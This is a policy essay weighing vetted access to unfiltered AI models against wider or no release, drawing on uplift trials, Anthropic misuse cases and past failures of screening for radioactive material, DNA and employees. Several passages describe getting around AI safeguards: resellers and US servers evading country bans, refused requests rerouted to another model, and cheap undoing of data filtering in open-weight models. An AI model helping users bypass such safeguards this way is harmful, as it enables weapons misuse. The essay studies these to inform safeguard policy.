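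The dispute was about proofs of concept, which demonstrate that an attacker could exploit a flaw. Stamos told Axios that Fable 5's ability to write them seemed to be what had alarmed the White House. A proof of concept can help someone carry out an attack, but it also helps defenders understand what to fix, and Stamos said they were in "a race right now to fix these bugs". According to the letter, other models could produce proofs of concept too, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet, and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7. If that is right, withholding Fable took a tool from people who obey the rules, while attackers could still use something similar.

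The letter opposed a government order, and a supporter of vetting could have signed it. Stamos distinguished Fable, the filtered public model, from the Mythos models, which could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack. The claim that rival models could do the same things as the model in question was about Fable. Anthropic had offered the Mythos models only to vetted organizations, and lifting the order on Mythos 5 would have restored those organizations' access.

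Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that restricting advanced AI "does not reduce cyber risk". Capdevielle argued that defenders must assume their adversaries already have frontier models, or earlier ones that are almost as powerful, and that restrictions put defenders at a disadvantage because only defenders follow them. This argument applies to vetting, at least for defenders who fail it or are still waiting. But it depends on attackers having something almost as good as the unfiltered model, which Capdevielle presented as a planning assumption rather than a measured fact.

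Even if attackers are behind, they may not stay there for long. In August 2026, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warned of "a limited window" before AI-enabled attacks become far more widespread. The shorter the window, the larger the share of it defenders lose while waiting for approval. If they have a six-month lead, for example, a two-month wait uses up a third of it.

SpecterOps (2026), a security company that signed OpenAI's letter, supports wider access partly because of its own experience. Its BloodHound tool maps the chains of permissions that an attacker could follow through a network, which lets defenders see the same paths as attackers and decide where to block them. The company still offers a community edition and free training materials. Its experience suggests that sharing knowledge of attacks can help defenders, although a tool that maps permissions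 is much less powerful than a model that writes exploits. OpenAI runs a trusted-access program, so when it calls for more defenders to have capable AI, it could mean that it should approve more of them.

Selective access also gives AI companies power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June 2026 that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but access to the best models now matters too, and Anthropic and OpenAI decide who gets it. Axios noted that this arrangement lets the two companies make money from frightening capabilities while keeping them from the public. OpenAI also has its own code-scanning agent, so it may be judging applications from competitors.

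Anthropic has since published criteria that make its decisions less arbitrary, but the company still writes the criteria and judges the applications. Carter and Butchello feared a bias toward established institutions in biology. The same bias could also shut out small security firms and organizations in poorer countries, some of which may have the weakest defenses.

### Some knowledge should reach nobody

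Wider access is hard to defend for knowledge that could help cause a pandemic. In *BioTIER*, the paper behind SecureBio's benchmark of biology prompts, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) propose letting verified scientists with institutional oversight ask about dual-use material, such as general methods for engineering viruses. For a much narrower set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, they propose that developers remove the material from the training data and have their models refuse to discuss it with anyone. They would make an exception only for researchers testing whether the removal worked, after additional, in-depth vetting.

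BioTIER would also let developers refuse questions about select agents, even from verified scientists. All other biology questions would stay open, including harmless ones about risky subjects.

Marshall and colleagues accept vetting for the middle category but warn that users may share credentials, institutions differ in how well they oversee staff, impostors may fake an affiliation, and identity checks don't reveal intentions. Those weaknesses matter most for the most dangerous material. If a model has never learned that material, switching off its classifiers won't release the material to anyone, whether an honest scientist, an insider or someone with a stolen key.

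Leaving data out of training seems to weaken models, at least those trained on biological sequences. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. The developers of the protein generator ESM3 left out viral proteins, and the model did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. The developers of the genome model Evo 2 left out viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms, and it performed poorly on tasks involving human viruses. But when some of Bloomfield's coauthors trained Evo 2 further on human viruses, it improved at predicting sequences it had not seen. The effect of leaving data out therefore lasts only until someone with a copy of the model and suitable data puts the knowledge back.

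These results don't show how well the method works on chatbots, which learn biology mostly from text. A chatbot might also work out a missing fact from related ones or find it through a web search. According to Wiblin's summary of the Moulange interview, undoing such filtering in an open-weight model costs hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing. The summary's forecast is that this will fall to thousands within two years, because effective computing power per dollar grows about tenfold a year. Hosted models are less vulnerable to having the filtering undone.

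Bloomfield and colleagues sort biological data into five levels and would leave the lowest, which contains the vast majority of the data, unrestricted. For the most sensitive data they propose secure computing environments, where approved researchers bring their code to the data and can take out only results that pass a check. They would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, because public health workers need to share it quickly. Their plan would keep hazardous knowledge out of general models, but somebody would still have to decide which scientists to trust with the data.

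One developer can't achieve much by removing this knowledge if others don't. Marshall and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, gave substantive answers to 95% of the prompts that they think models should refuse to answer for ordinary users. They did not test whether the answers were accurate or would help anyone cause harm. They want all leading developers to adopt the same minimum standard, because otherwise a malicious user can choose the most permissive model that is capable enough.

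### Tighter vetting, wider release or no release

The objections affect different parts of the earlier sum of harm from vetted users, leaked access and outsiders. Bunn and Sagan's warning suggests that developers may underestimate the harm from vetted users. If Capdevielle is right, restriction barely reduces the harm from outsiders, and the sum omits attacks that defenders could have prevented if they had the model. Removing knowledge from training data would reduce the harm from both vetted users and leaks, but it would also prevent any good that vetted users would have done with that knowledge.

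The remedies conflict most clearly when applied to one person. Suppose a security engineer at a small water company wants an unfiltered model to test the company's control systems. Someone worried about insiders would ask for a background check, a second person's approval for risky work and a full record of the engineer's requests. Someone worried about delay would give the engineer access today, because the company may have nobody to handle that paperwork and attackers won't wait for it. If developers decided that no model should be able to attack control systems, the engineer couldn't get a model for this work, however good the application.

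A developer could still use different remedies in different fields, and it is consistent to want more defenders to have Mythos and no one to have a model that knows the most dangerous biology. The demand for wider release comes from cybersecurity, where defenders can often fix a flaw they find before anyone exploits it. The demand for no release comes from biology, where a new vaccine takes much longer than a software patch. Cyberattack skills would also be harder to remove from a model, because finding a flaw in a program draws on the same knowledge as writing and repairing one.

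### The facts in dispute

Supporters of vetting and its three groups of critics disagree partly about values, such as how much power a private company should have. But much of the disagreement depends on six factual questions:

1. **Does dangerous help matter more to novices or to experts?** If novices gain most, excluding the public removes most of the added danger. If people with some training gain most, vetting may admit the very group that developers should worry about.
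2. **How well does screening find people who would do harm?** Stricter vetting is worth its cost only if the extra checks catch some of them. If they don't, developers have to rely on monitoring or withhold the capability.
3. **Who actually reaches the unfiltered models?** Colleagues, contractors and thieves may all use access that a developer granted to someone else. If this is common, even perfect decisions about applicants would leave much of the risk in place.
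4. **How often do trained and screened people cause accidents?** Vetting for good intentions does nothing about honest mistakes, and wider release would let more people make them.
5. **How well do experts judge their own risks?** Developers often rely on what applicants report about their own work and security. The BioTIER recommendation also depends on experts, who decided which topics were too dangerous for their colleagues.
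6. **How long does restriction keep a capability scarce, and what does it cost defenders?** A long delay for attackers favors vetting. If the delay is short, the case for giving defenders quick access gets stronger, and a single developer gains little by removing knowledge that rival models still contain.

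## Whether dangerous help matters more to novices or to experts

Mistakes in vetting matter much more if AI mainly makes skilled people more dangerous than if it mainly helps novices. If it mainly helps novices, keeping the public out prevents most of the harm, even if a developer admits a few of the wrong people.

AI can increase novices' chance of success by a larger multiple than experts' while adding fewer percentage points. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that AI quadruples a novice's chance of making a biological weapon from 0.01% to 0.04%, and raises an expert's chance by a fifth, from 5% to 6%. The expert's chance rises by a full percentage point, about 33 times the novice's increase of 0.03 points. Uplift trials usually report relative gains, so a large multiple for novices isn't enough to tell which group should worry a developer more. The total added risk also depends on how many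 people in each group would try, and novices vastly outnumber experts.

The earlier three-term sum gave one ill-intentioned expert the same weight as 100 ordinary people. Nobody has measured that ratio, but several kinds of evidence are relevant to it.

### Two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

A model reaches the lower of Anthropic's two capability thresholds in this field if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's criteria, lists Claude Mythos Preview as having probably crossed this threshold. According to the same assessment, the model saves even experts substantial time.

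The higher threshold concerns novel weapons, where the obstacle is a shortage of people who know enough to design them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic reworded this threshold in its August 2026 risk report. A model used to meet the threshold if it significantly helped with such work, but now it has to "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise, which is harder. A model below the new threshold may still help experts a great deal, because it could save a weapons scientist months of work without being able to replace that scientist.

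In the August report, Anthropic rated the risks from known and novel weapons as both low, with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones, according to a news report on Webull. It did not conclude that its models could replace scarce experts. These ratings describe the risk that remains with Anthropic's safeguards in place, so they don't measure what a model could do for someone exempt from the classifiers. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic placed the model below the higher threshold but judged that, without safeguards, it could significantly help well-resourced groups.

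thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critical commentary, sets out the reasoning behind the ratings. Anthropic assumes that AI makes little difference to well-resourced groups that want a known weapon, because they could make one anyway. thezvi objects that making a task much easier still matters, even for people who could already do it. For novel weapons, Anthropic estimates a 1–10% chance that a given group attempts one, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that somebody then uses the weapon or lets it escape. Multiplying the top of each range gives 1 in 500 per group. Anthropic's upper estimate for the total is 1 in 50 per decade, which fits if there are about ten such groups. thezvi thinks several of these figures are too low, and points out that the chance of success should itself depend on how much AI helps.

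### What AI does for novices

The best evidence on novices comes from controlled trials that compare people using AI and the internet with people using the internet alone. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefense experts graded the plans. Participants with access to Claude 4 models without safeguards, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group and made far fewer critical errors. A similar experiment in 2023 found no significant difference, so the models had probably improved in between. But these trials tested only written plans, and trials of this type have been small, often with only eight to ten people.

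Laboratory work is a harder test. Anthropic's first trial, in 2024, had eight participants, used basic procedures, and found no uplift, partly because the people without AI did surprisingly well. Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts, then ran a far larger trial funded by an industry group and a pandemic-prevention nonprofit.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people with almost no laboratory experience who spent eight weeks in a fully equipped lab. Working alone, the participants attempted five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. They had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. Half could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers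 off.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Growing cells was the one core task that many people completed. 69% of the AI group succeeded at it, compared with 55% of the other group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

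This result is weak evidence that AI had no effect, because so few people in either group finished. The team had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. The result is better evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn ordinary people into competent virologists. The participants also had an easier job than a real attacker, since somebody else had built and stocked the lab.

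*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result with models of the same generation. The researchers, mostly from Scale AI and SecureBio, gave 57 novices problems to solve on a computer. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one coding task each, either with or without AI. Novices with AI were 4.2 times as accurate as novices without it, with an uncertainty range of 2.6 to 6.9. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken.

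AI quadrupled novices' accuracy on on-screen tasks but helped them much less, if at all, with laboratory work. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark questions, which experts write in technical language, are a poor guide to how much a model will help a novice. A novice may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. In their trial, the models often supplied incorrect genetic sequences and materials, and participants asked for the right materials no more often with AI than without it. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by a researcher who worked on the trial, explains that the trial was motivated by a contrasting result. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was beating 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

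Neither study compared experts with AI to experts without it. The experts in Zhang and colleagues' study had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so their scores are a benchmark for the novices and can't be used to estimate how much AI would have helped a virologist. Active Site checked whether participants with more biology experience gained more from AI, and found no sign of it on the cell-growing task. But it had recruited only novices, so we can't infer much about professionals from that result.

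*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a response to the Active Site trial, makes the stronger criticism that novice uplift is the wrong thing to measure, since uplift for experts matters more and comes first. That may be right, but Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who were using them. On some computer tasks, then, the novices made the results worse, and an expert might have little to add either.

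All three sets of results come from models more than a year old. Since then, Anthropic's view of what its models can do for experts has changed more than its view of what they can do for novices. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that 2025 models such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 tested well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. The company can no longer give that assurance for current models. The trials may therefore understate the effect on novices, and they took place before there was much reason to expect an effect on experts.

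### What experts get from the same model

The most detailed comparison of novices and experts using the same AI comes from ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. An accountant who knew exactly what a bookkeeping script had to do could count as an expert without knowing how to program.

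Experts got more work out of each instruction. A typical novice's prompt led Claude to take about five actions and write 600 words, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this gap arises because the two groups bring different tasks. When Anthropic compared similar tasks, each step up the expertise scale added 9% to the actions and 13% to the words. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 1.4 times as many actions and 1.6 times as many words.

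Users with more expertise also succeeded more often. Novices reached a verified success, such as working code that passed its tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When something went wrong, novices gave up without writing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate. This fits Richard Moulange's view that AI most helps people in the middle of the skill range, since a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough to direct the model well.

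The study doesn't prove that view, because it has no comparison group without AI. Experts would have succeeded more often anyway, and a novice who succeeds 15% of the time with Claude might have had no chance without it. Programming is also very different from weapons work. But the study does give a rough estimate of the advantage of knowing how to direct a model. Experts succeed about twice as often and get perhaps 50% more work from each instruction. If a malicious expert is 100 times as dangerous as a malicious novice, nearly all of that difference has to come from what the expert has besides the model, such as practical skill, colleagues and a laboratory.

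Those things matter less in cybersecurity, where an attacker mainly needs a computer. In the September report, Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its cases include a politically motivated hacker and several criminals who each ran campaigns against multiple victims. A year earlier, such campaigns would have required many skilled people. The report's conventional weapons cases look more like the biology ones. In the four cases of actual weapons development, people who already had hardware expertise used Claude to write or improve the accompanying software and documents.

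### Scientists who hid from Anthropic

The September report also gives the best public evidence on who seeks dangerous biological help from AI. Anthropic describes five cases, all involving working scientists who got around its ban on use from certain countries, often through resellers or servers in the United States. It withholds the names of the countries and institutions and does not allege that any of the scientists intended harm.

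| Research | Apparent user | Claude model | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Virologists, for work at a military institute | Not stated | Classifiers blocked the grant application. The resale platform sent refused requests to a competitor's model, and the project later got editing help from Claude |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | A researcher at a credible institution | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Classifiers on stronger models confined the work to these weak ones, which gave mostly clerical help |
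| How orthopoxviruses, the smallpox family, evade immunity | A reseller's customer, for a state-associated laboratory | Opus 5 | Claude drafted a full grant application in about an hour |
| Cataloguing and optimizing venom toxins | A researcher in a state-supported program | Not stated | Classifiers mostly let the work through |
| Redesigning toxins by computer | A researcher in a national program | Not stated | Classifiers mostly let the work through. The researcher told Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports |

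The users were fairly clearly trained researchers, since they were planning experiments, analyzing data and applying for research funds. Their intentions are unclear, because all five projects could serve medicine or public health, and the venom work explicitly aimed to find painkillers and antidepressants. Any scientist in a banned country would also have to hide their location to use Claude, whatever the purpose. Being vague about which toxins a project involves is more suspicious, though it might only reflect government secrecy.

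The cases also do not show that AI gave these scientists a dangerous capability. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves an expert time, but the expert still has to do the experiments. Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that researchers linked to hostile states regularly get around its controls, not that a Claude-assisted biological threat is close. It also chose the cases because they were notable. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Such a search finds professionals because it looks at institutions, so it cannot show what share of dangerous users are professionals.

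The cases do weaken the idea that dangerous experts must be ill-intentioned. Anthropic compares them to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive research, and some learned the real purpose only after promotion. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably still run offensive biological and chemical programs. A scientist working for one of them might use a model in good faith and still contribute to a weapon. The three-term sum counts only ill-intentioned people, so it would leave out that scientist.

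Anthropic concludes from the toxin cases that classifiers can't stop the bad uses of such research while allowing the good ones, and that trusted-user programs are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. This makes sense for these five cases, because none of the users was in a vetting program, and they would have been rejected if they had applied and said truthfully where they worked.

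### Aum Shinrikyo

Expertise does not guarantee success with biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that killed more than a dozen people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had first spent years trying to use botulinum toxin and anthrax. It had money, buildings and a biological program led by a member with graduate training in virology. It released material in and around Tokyo several times, but nobody is known to have died from these releases. Scientists later found that the anthrax in a sample from the site of a 1993 release was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

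Aum's members could probably have earned university posts, and some would have looked qualified on an application form. But they had not trained in weapons, and their degrees in neighboring fields did not give them the practical knowledge they lacked. This is a reason not to treat every trained biologist as 100 times as dangerous as a member of the public. However, a good AI advisor might be most useful to a group with a laboratory, years of patience and one serious gap in its knowledge. The model would have to identify mistakes the group had missed, and no trial has tested a model with a team like this.

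Aum had more success with chemistry, where it also had trained people and made sarin that worked. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, had no AI. These cases fit a pattern in which AI help with known weapons adds little for specialists, who don't need it, or for complete novices, who can't use it, and adds most for the people in between. With novel weapons, even specialists lack some of the knowledge they need, which is why Anthropic treats novel weapons separately.

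### How much an expert should count

The weight given to an expert relative to a novice should differ between cybersecurity and biology. In cybersecurity, AI agents can now carry out much of an attack themselves, so a figure well below 100 seems reasonable. In biology, the Active Site results suggest that a malicious novice with a mid-2025 model remained unlikely to succeed, so experts count for more. A figure of 100 or higher is plausible there for people with the right specialty and a laboratory, but much too high for the average person with a biology degree. Better models could raise or lower the biology figure, depending on whether they first get better at filling gaps in specialists' knowledge or at guiding beginners through lab work.

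The weighting also matters less than whether the dangerous experts are inside or outside the vetted group. The table below repeats the earlier invented example, in which 0.01 ill-intentioned experts would pass vetting and 5% of ill-intentioned outsiders get through the filters. In the last two rows, one of the 100 ill-intentioned outsiders is an expert.

| One ill-intentioned expert counts for | Open to everyone | Filters for everyone | Filters, with vetted users exempt |
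|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ordinary people | 100 | 5.01 | 5.15 |
| 100 | 101 | 5.05 | 6.05 |
| 1,000 | 110 | 5.5 | 15 |
| 100, with one expert among the outsiders | 200 | 10 | 11 |
| 1,000, with one expert among the outsiders | 1,109 | 55 | 65 |

If all the dangerous experts could pass vetting, raising their weight to 1,000 means that exempting vetted users nearly triples total harm compared with filtering everyone. If even one such expert is outside the vetted group, most of the harm comes from that person getting past the filters, and the exemptions add less than a fifth. Giving experts more weight therefore strengthens the case for blocking unvetted experts as well as the case against exempting vetted ones.

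The scientists in Anthropic's September cases were all outside the vetted group. This gives some support to the last two rows, but Anthropic has published no comparable search of its vetted users.

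## How well screening finds people who would do harm

Undercover tests give the most direct evidence on impostors, because the testers know who lied and can count how often the lie worked. AI developers don't seem to have published such tests of their trusted-access programs, so the closest evidence comes from older systems for vetting buyers of radioactive material and synthetic DNA. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has tested the controls on radioactive material three times with sham companies. A team from MIT ran a similar test on DNA suppliers.

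| Test | Attempts | Successes | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007: sham companies apply for licenses to hold radioactive material | 2 | 1 | The regulator paused licensing and later required visits to unknown applicants |
| 2015: the same test, after those changes | 3 | 1 | More training for examiners |
| 2021–22: sham companies order material with forged licenses | 3 | 2 | Reminders to sellers; a rule making them check licenses failed in 2024 |
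| 2023: disguised orders for fragments of 1918 influenza | 38 | 36 | No lasting federal requirement; the government withdrew a planned one in 2025 |

Insiders are harder to study. They pass vetting under their own names, and the only ones anybody can count are those who got caught.

### Sham companies and radioactive material

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses hospitals, builders and other users of radioactive material, and most states run their own licensing under an agreement with it. *Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) describes how investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) incorporated two companies that did no business and applied for a license for each. The NRC mailed the first company its license in about four weeks. NRC guidance listed 12 screening steps, such as searching for the company online, but examiners could skip them if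 they saw nothing suspicious. The examiner asked the company to certify that it would bring its equipment back to the office between jobs. The company had no office, but the investigators faxed a letter certifying this anyway.

The second application went to a state whose examiners always visited new applicants. When the examiner mentioned the visit, the investigators withdrew.

The investigators then altered the quantity of radioactive material allowed by the NRC license and sent copies to two suppliers. Both agreed to sell, and one offered a discount for buying more. Together the orders reached category 3 on an international scale that runs from 1, the most dangerous, to 5. Material in categories 1 to 3 can cause permanent injury.

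Before the next test, the NRC told examiners to visit every unknown applicant and to stop presuming good faith. The investigators made the new applications in the first half of 2015, according to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) says they rented space for three sham companies and left it empty so that any careful visitor would reject the applications.

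Two of the three regulators asked the investigators' company for evidence that it qualified for a license. One requested business documents that the company didn't have, and couldn't confirm the work history of its radiation safety officer, which the investigators had made up. The other wanted to see secure storage and warning signs in place before issuing a license. The third accepted promises that the company would build its facilities and hire qualified staff later, and its official handed over the license at the end of the visit.

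The third regulator used a longer and more detailed application form than the other two, and it was rated satisfactory in every area of its latest performance review. One of the two regulators that refused had recently been under special oversight because of problems with its licensing staff. A longer form apparently adds little if officials don't check the answers, and a good review doesn't show whether they do. After getting the license, the investigators altered it again and got two sellers to agree to supply amounts that added up to a category 2 quantity.

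In the third test, GAO investigators forged licenses instead of applying for them. *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (GAO, 2022) reports that they paid two sellers and had the material shipped, then refused delivery so that it would be returned. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* adds that the investigators had set up five shell companies with websites, and that a third order failed because someone recognized the license as a fake.

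All three tests exploited the same gap. A seller of category 3 material may accept a buyer's copy of a license without checking with the regulator that it is genuine, although this check is required for larger quantities. NRC (2024) describes a proposed rule that would have extended the check to category 3, either through an online system or with the office that issued the license. The commissioners could not reach a decision in March 2024, so the rule lapsed, and GAO found no further action by March 2026. The NRC has also postponed tests of features that would make licenses harder to forge, and now expects to finish the tests in 2027.

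The NRC moved slowly because its officials thought that a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, would do too little harm to justify an emergency order if it contained a category 3 quantity. They were counting prompt deaths and radiation injuries. GAO also counted evacuation deaths, which it estimated in the hundreds, and economic costs, which it estimated in the billions of dollars. The two agencies agreed that sellers should check licenses but disagreed about how urgent it was. GAO reports that the NRC had not implemented 11 of the 18 recommendations it received between 2012 and 2024.

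Five applications, two of which won licenses, are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The 2015 test also made the examiners' job easier by leaving the office unfurnished, which a determined impostor would not have done. But GAO's investigators did not risk prison, so the tests can't measure how many real impostors never apply because they expect to be caught.

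Impostors can also improve their odds by applying repeatedly. If each application had a one-in-three chance of approval, someone who could make four independent attempts would have about an 80% chance of being approved at least once.

### Disguised orders for influenza DNA

The MIT test had a much higher success rate, but the result is harder to interpret. In *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, Esvelt (2024) told a Senate committee that the team, with the FBI's approval, had ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies. The buyer gave a false name, falsely claimed to work for an organization that did no laboratory work of its own, and had never been involved in influenza research. Thirty-six of the companies shipped the DNA. All of this was legal, although the complete virus is a select agent.

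The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade group whose members commit to screening, called the study misleading. Twelve of the companies in the test were members. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), the consortium replied that the suppliers knew the orders had links to prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. The study's account differs from the consortium's on what the suppliers knew about the buyer. If the consortium is right, the test is weaker evidence of how suppliers would treat a stranger. It would still suggest that they give a lot of weight to a link to a famous laboratory, which an impostor could claim to have.

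The test also did not separate two possible failures, one in the software that screens sequences and the other in the supplier's check of the customer. Suppliers check customers most closely when the software flags a sequence, but the team had disguised the sequences so that the software might miss them, and an order that isn't flagged may never get the closer check. According to an article on the University of Nebraska Medical Center's website, the researchers concluded that nearly all screening practices in use in October 2023 failed to reject "lightly disguised orders". *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, from the engineering-biology consortium EBRC, describes a plan for a test that could separate the two failures by varying both the customers and the sequences.

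Smaller tests had similar results but are weaker evidence. Epstein and colleagues recount that in 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to order a short piece of smallpox DNA to a house in London. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, describes how a short fragment of Ebola arrived at its authors' coworking space "with zero questions". A short fragment is far from a working virus, and suppliers in 2006 reportedly did not screen pieces that small.

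Suppliers find this hard for good reasons. Esvelt told the senators that suppliers don't want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorized people, but nobody tells them which researchers and projects are legitimate. Epstein and colleagues add that DNA has become steadily cheaper while the experts who investigate doubtful orders have not, so checking is a growing share of the price. Companies may also hesitate to report their own customers to the police. An AI developer that sells subscriptions to security firms has similar problems.

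Researchers can fix screening software faster than they can fix customer checks. In October 2025 a team from Microsoft, DNA suppliers and other organizations showed that AI-designed sequences could get past some of the software. The team also produced a patch, and in a second attempt the software caught all but 3% of the malicious orders. Rules on customer checks weakened in May 2025, when the US government rescinded a framework that would have made federally funded scientists buy only from suppliers that screen orders and check customers who want hazardous sequences. No replacement had appeared by June 2026. A Senate bill from January 2026 would require every seller to make such checks.

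### Workers with stolen identities

North Korea earns foreign currency by getting IT workers hired abroad under false names. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers use the stolen identities of 68 Americans to get jobs at more than 300 US companies. KnowBe4, which trains other companies' staff in security, disclosed in 2024 that it had hired a North Korean IT worker after four video interviews and a background check.

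KnowBe4's background check on a new employee found no problems because the identity the worker gave belonged to a real American with no convictions. Such a check can't establish that the applicant is the person named. The vetting failed, but monitoring worked. KnowBe4's security software raised an alarm when the employee's laptop began loading malware, and the company said that the worker got no access to its data.

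These workers mostly wanted wages, so the number of placements doesn't measure how many attacks were planned. But the placements show that many ordinary employers, including a security company, fail to detect false identities. This matters for trusted-access programs in which the developer vets the employer and relies on it to vet everyone else.

### Bruce Ivins and the missed signs

Bruce Ivins, whom investigators blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, worked at the US Army's infectious-disease laboratory in Fort Detrick, Maryland. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence against him. The Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone and closed the case in 2010.

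A panel of behavioral experts led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff studied Ivins's sealed medical records and concluded in 2011 that he should never have held a clearance. As a younger man, Ivins had burgled sorority houses, and in 2000 he told a counselor about a plan to poison someone. The panel found that the Army already had signs of his psychiatric treatment and could have learned of disqualifying behavior from his medical records if it had followed them up.

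The panel already knew whom the FBI blamed when it began its review, and warning signs are easier to see in hindsight. Many people who never hurt anyone have had psychiatric treatment, so treatment by itself is a poor sign of danger. Burglary and a plan to poison someone are much stronger signs, but the Army would have learned of them only by asking.

The scientific evidence against Ivins was also weaker than the FBI had suggested. Investigators had traced the anthrax in the letters to a flask in his care. In 2011 a National Academies committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with this link, but that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The FBI's case therefore also rested on Ivins's behavior, his late hours in the laboratory and other circumstantial evidence. If Ivins was innocent, the missed signs did not predict the attack, though the clearance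 process would still have failed by its own standards.

Since 2003, anyone who handles select agents in the United States has needed an FBI security risk assessment. The FBI checks fingerprints and databases for specific legal bars, such as a serious criminal conviction or being a fugitive. Thousands of people hold this approval, and the FBI approves nearly everyone who applies. This could mean that people with a disqualifying record don't apply, or that few scientists of any kind have one. Ivins's case suggests the second explanation matters, because he had no conviction for the burglaries and went on working with anthrax for years under the new system.

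The government later added suitability reviews and continuing monitoring for people with access to the most dangerous select agents. Experts disagreed about how much screening to require. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against a national reliability program for everyone who handles select agents. It found too little evidence that such programs stop insiders from doing harm, and concluded that the burden on laboratories wasn't justified.

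### Security professionals who turned to crime

Two recent cybersecurity cases are closer to the AI programs, because the offenders did the kind of work that those programs exist to support.

Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the defense contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. He received about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, and prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million. When Trenchant learned in 2024 that one of its products had leaked, it put Williams in charge of the investigation. He pleaded guilty to theft of trade secrets in October 2025 and was sentenced to just over seven years in February 2026.

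Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at the security company Sygnia, and Kevin Martin negotiated with ransomware gangs for DigitalMint's clients. In 2023 they and a third person attacked several companies, using ransomware that the BlackCat gang supplied for a share of the proceeds. A medical-device maker in Florida paid them more than $1 million. Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty in December 2025 to conspiring to commit extortion.

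An application from any of these people could have looked excellent. Anthropic lists incident response among the uses for its Defense tier. A company like Trenchant has the trained staff, government customers and record of finding flaws that count in an applicant's favor for the higher tiers. None of this would have revealed that its general manager was selling exploits.

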